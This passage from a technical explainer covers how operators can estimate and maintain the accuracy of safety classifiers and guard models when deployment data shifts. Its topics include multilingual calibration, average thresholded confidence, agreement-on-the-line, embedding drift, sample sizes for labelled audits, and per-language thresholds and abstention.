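| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Mean of 13 languages | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, so the models became more overconfident. In Tamil, 10% of the accepted answers were wrong, twice the rate the threshold allowed in English. The average gap may be larger for text that people write themselves. A language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and accuracy fell only 0.6 points on those, compared with 4.1 points on human translations.

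Task difficulty may explain part of this pattern. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial language models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A shift to harder inputs would therefore tend to increase overconfidence, while a shift to easier ones might reduce it.

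Guard models can lose calibration when the chat model they check changes. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) measured Llama Guard's expected calibration error on responses from ten chat models and found that it ranged from 10.5% for Llama 2 to 49.4% for Solar. Temperature scaling reduced the average only from 31.7% to 29.0%. An operator who replaces the chat model may therefore also need to recalibrate the guard.

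ECE doesn't always rise when deployment inputs differ from test inputs. In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a commercial classification model, on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages. Its ECE was lower than in Indonesian on two of the three datasets, by 3.6 and 2.0 points, and not significantly different on the third, although they had predicted it would be higher.

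Fadli and colleagues concluded that Jev's confidence ranked its errors less well in the regional languages. They measured the error rate among the k most confident answers, averaged over every k. This average also rises when a model makes more errors, as Jev did, so it doesn't measure ranking alone. Du and colleagues' evidence is cleaner because they used AUROC, which here is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. AUROC fell from 88.9% in English to an average of 86.7% in the other languages.

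Some developers train a separate model to predict whether an answer will be right. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) found that such predictors fail to transfer when the mix of queries changes, because they learn which kinds of query were easy in training. The average log-probability of the tokens in the answer, which requires no training, was a much more reliable predictor under these changes.

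### Average thresholded confidence

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed an estimate that doesn't require confidence to equal accuracy. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) works as follows:

1. Measure the error on labelled source data. Suppose the model gets 80 of 1,000 messages wrong, or 8%.
2. Find the confidence cut-off that 8% of the source messages fall below. Suppose it is 0.70.
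3. Count the unlabelled deployment messages below the same cut-off. If 1,500 of 10,000 fall below 0.70, the estimated error is 15%.

The 80 source messages below the cut-off don't have to be the 80 that the model got wrong. The model may have got 50 of them wrong and 30 right, and got another 30 wrong above the cut-off. The two groups of 30 cancel out, and the estimate is accurate in deployment if the corresponding groups there are also equal in size.

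Garg and colleagues tested ATC on a small fine-tuned language model. On Amazon reviews, its estimates were off by 1.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.4 for estimates based on mean confidence. On online comments labelled for toxicity, they were off by 7.1 points, compared with 11.0. Estimates that are off by 7 points on average are not much use if the true error rate is around 10%. In image experiments with subtypes of objects that were missing from training, ATC was off by 7 to 18 points on average.

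ATC fails when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose a fifth of deployment messages come from a new community whose slang the classifier misreads. It gets half of these messages wrong, always with confidence above 0.70, and does as well as before on the rest:

- The true error is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%.
- The ATC estimate is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 0% = 6.4%.

The error rate has doubled, but the estimate is lower than the original 8%, so the classifier appears to have improved.

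The AI-text detector that Shen and colleagues tested on unfamiliar topics made this kind of error. Because nearly all of its scores were close to 0 or 1, ATC with a confidence cut-off of 0.95 would estimate an error rate of 0.6%, when the detector was wrong about 31% of the time. (A cut-off closer to 1 might give a better estimate.)

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

*Agreement-on-the-Line* estimates the line relating models' accuracy on the original test data to their accuracy on shifted data. It does this without labels for the shifted data, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. When the accuracies of several neural networks fall on a line, their agreement rates usually fall on a line with nearly the same slope and intercept.

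Suppose models A and B agree on 90% of source messages and 80% of deployment messages, while A and C agree on 84% and 72%. Applying the inverse-normal transformation to these rates gives two points, and the line through them has a slope of 0.90 and an intercept of −0.31. If model A is right on 92% of source messages, its predicted deployment accuracy is Φ(0.90 × 1.41 − 0.31), or about 83%. With more models, the operator can check whether the transformed agreement rates lie on a line, and ignore the estimate if they don't.

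Models fine-tuned from the same base may make the same mistakes and so agree too often. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making them differ: randomizing the output layer's initial weights, reordering the training examples, and training on different subsets of the data. Only random output layers reliably produced matching lines. With the other two, models agreed too much on the shifted data, so the method underestimated the loss of accuracy. For question answering on Reddit posts, the estimates were off by 3.5% of the true score with random output layers, 9.6% with reordered data and 13.9% with different subsets.

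A guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" with its existing output layer can't use random output layers. But the developer could fine-tune several different base models, which also worked for language tasks. The table gives the average errors, again as percentages of the true score, for a collection of GPT, OPT and Llama models that also had different output layers:

| Shifted data | Agreement line | Agreement rate alone | ATC |
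|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, new genres (MNLI) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Inference, image captions (SNLI) | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.6 | 26.6 | 19.1 |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 3.6 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| Questions about New York Times articles | 1.6 | 23.5 | 4.0 |
| Questions about new Wikipedia articles | 6.3 | 25.2 | 5.2 |

The line predicted accuracy far better than the agreement rate alone in question answering, but no better on the two classification tasks, which are closer to what a guard does. ATC was at a disadvantage in question answering because it was designed for classification. The line also did not reliably predict accuracy for models used without fine-tuning.

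Measures of agreement between models cannot detect errors that all the models share. If an operator changes its policy on reclaimed slurs, models fine-tuned on the old labels may keep agreeing while all of them are wrong under the new policy.

### When the embeddings change but the messages do not

Some safety classifiers take as input a language model's embeddings, the vectors it uses to represent texts. Updating the language model can change these vectors even if users send the same messages as before. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (March 2026). They trained a linear classifier on embeddings of online comments, half of them toxic, then added random noise to the embeddings of 2,000 test comments without changing the classifier.

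The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. At the highest noise level, ECE rose from 1.2% to 22.6%. An operator tracking mean confidence would probably notice the 0.12 drop, but would badly underestimate the damage by assuming accuracy was now 73%.

Sahoo and colleagues simulated drift by adding noise to embeddings, without updating any model, and the drift was probably much larger than they describe. The classifier collapsed at a noise level of 0.02, which they equate with turning each embedding by about 1 degree. But their formula adds noise of that size to each of the 896 coordinates, so the total length of the noise would be 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6. Since the embedding has length 1, this would turn it by about 31 degrees.

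They also report a collapse after adding the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because such a shift should change all of a linear classifier's scores by nearly the same amount and barely change their order. They acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and that nobody knows how large the drift usually is in production. So the experiment shows that a classifier can fail while staying confident, but not that ordinary updates cause such failures.

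An operator can check for this problem without new labels. The original test messages still have the same right answers, so the operator can run them through the updated language model and score the classifier again before release.

### Changes in the input and changes in accuracy

Operators can also watch for changes in the messages themselves, such as new words, topics or languages. But a large change in the text may do no harm. When Du and colleagues moved questions from English to other languages, nearly all the words changed in every task. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points in natural language inference but by only 0.1 points in topic classification. An alarm based on the text alone would have treated the two tasks alike. (MAUVE had a similar weakness in the WildChat experiments.)

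Accuracy can also fall without any change in the text, for example when a new policy changes the right answers or an update changes the embeddings.

Even a perfect measurement of the change in the text can't settle how accuracy has changed. Garg and colleagues prove that, for an arbitrary classifier, source data and unlabelled deployment data determine accuracy only if some assumption about the shift also determines the right answers. Suppose a guard flags every message that contains violent words. In the test, 10% of messages are harmful, and violent words appear in 90% of the harmful messages and 10% of the harmless ones. After release, the share of messages with violent words rises from 18% to 50%. There are two possible explanations:

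| | Test | Deployment: harm is more common | Deployment: violent words are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with violent words | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of these that are harmful | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Guard's error rate | 10% | 10% | 26% |

In the middle column, harmful and harmless messages are each worded as they were in the test, but half of all messages are now harmful (label shift). In the last column, a message with violent words is as likely to be harmful as it was in the test (covariate shift). The guard receives the same texts and gives the same scores in both cases, so only labels can show whether its error rate is 10% or 26%.

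### A small labelled sample for each group

A few hundred labels are often enough to answer such questions. If e is the error rate in a random sample of n messages, the 95% interval is roughly

e ± 1.96 √(e(1 − e) / n)

With an error rate of 10%, the margins are:

| Labelled messages | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.3 points |
| 200 | ±4.2 points |
| 500 | ±2.6 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.3 points |

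So 200 labels place the error rate between about 6% and 14%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious failure in one language. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves, in a formal setting, that evaluation needs a minimum number of labels, however much unlabelled data is available.

The operator should choose the sample size separately for each language or user group. If 1% of messages are in Tamil, a random sample of 2,000 messages will contain only about 20 in Tamil, which gives a margin of error of 13 points for that language. The same 2,000 labels could instead be divided among ten languages, with 200 messages each.

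Comparisons between groups are less precise than estimates for a single group. With 200 labels in each of two languages and an error rate near 10%, the margin for the difference is about 5.9 points, so a measured gap of 4 points could easily be due to chance. An operator who audits 20 languages should expect about one of the 20 intervals to miss the true error rate, so it makes sense to label a second sample before retraining a model because of one bad result.

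When harmful messages are rare, a random sample of 200 messages contains too few of them to estimate a guard model's false-negative rate, but enough harmless ones to estimate its false-positive rate. To estimate precision, the operator can label 200 messages that the guard model flagged.

Easily collected signals, such as another model's judgement of each answer, can reduce the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) estimated how a small model's accuracy varied across a set of commonsense questions. Its best method, LACE, used these signals with 50 labels and had almost as low a squared error as using 200 labels alone. However, some of the other methods that combined labels with such signals were less accurate than using the labels alone.

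### Resetting thresholds and abstaining

The labelled samples can also be used to set a new threshold for each group. Du and colleagues did this for each language, again aiming for 95% accuracy among accepted answers. The English threshold had given 92.5% on held-out questions. The new thresholds averaged 93.7% with 50 labels, 94.7% with 200 and 94.9% with 500.

However, the new thresholds accepted fewer answers. In English, the models accepted 85% of their answers, compared with an average of 73% in the other languages and 60% in Tamil. For 1,000 Tamil messages, the two thresholds compare roughly as follows:

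| | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Left for a person or another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English threshold | 800 | 80 | 200 |
| Tamil threshold | 600 | 30 | 400 |

The Tamil threshold sends 200 more messages for review, which prevents 50 errors, but the model had already classified the other 150 correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does and how much work a review takes.

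Operators who need accurate probabilities can instead rescale the confidence for each language. With 500 labels per language, temperature scaling reduced the models' average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but with 50 labels it brought no improvement. For two-class classifiers, it also left the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it can't help separate a guard's right answers from its wrong ones.

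Abstention can also fail because the old threshold is too strict. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested a method that answers only when it can certify a limit on the error rate. With a threshold based only on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Qwen and Gemma models answered none of the questions in ARC Challenge, another multiple-choice test. The method needed labelled examples from ARC to certify answers there.

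A system that abstains on a message can pass it to another model. Fadli and colleagues sent the 30% of emotion decisions in which Jev was least confident to IndoBERT, a model fine-tuned on the regional languages. The combined F1 was 67.6, compared with 62.9 for Jev alone and 64.7 for IndoBERT alone, so the two models must have made partly different errors.

The share of messages passed to a second model also has to suit the deployment data. For sentiment, a validation sample suggested sending only 5% of decisions to Laya, another fine-tuned model. Laya was much better on the test data than the validation sample had indicated, and the combination scored 2.1 points below Laya alone.
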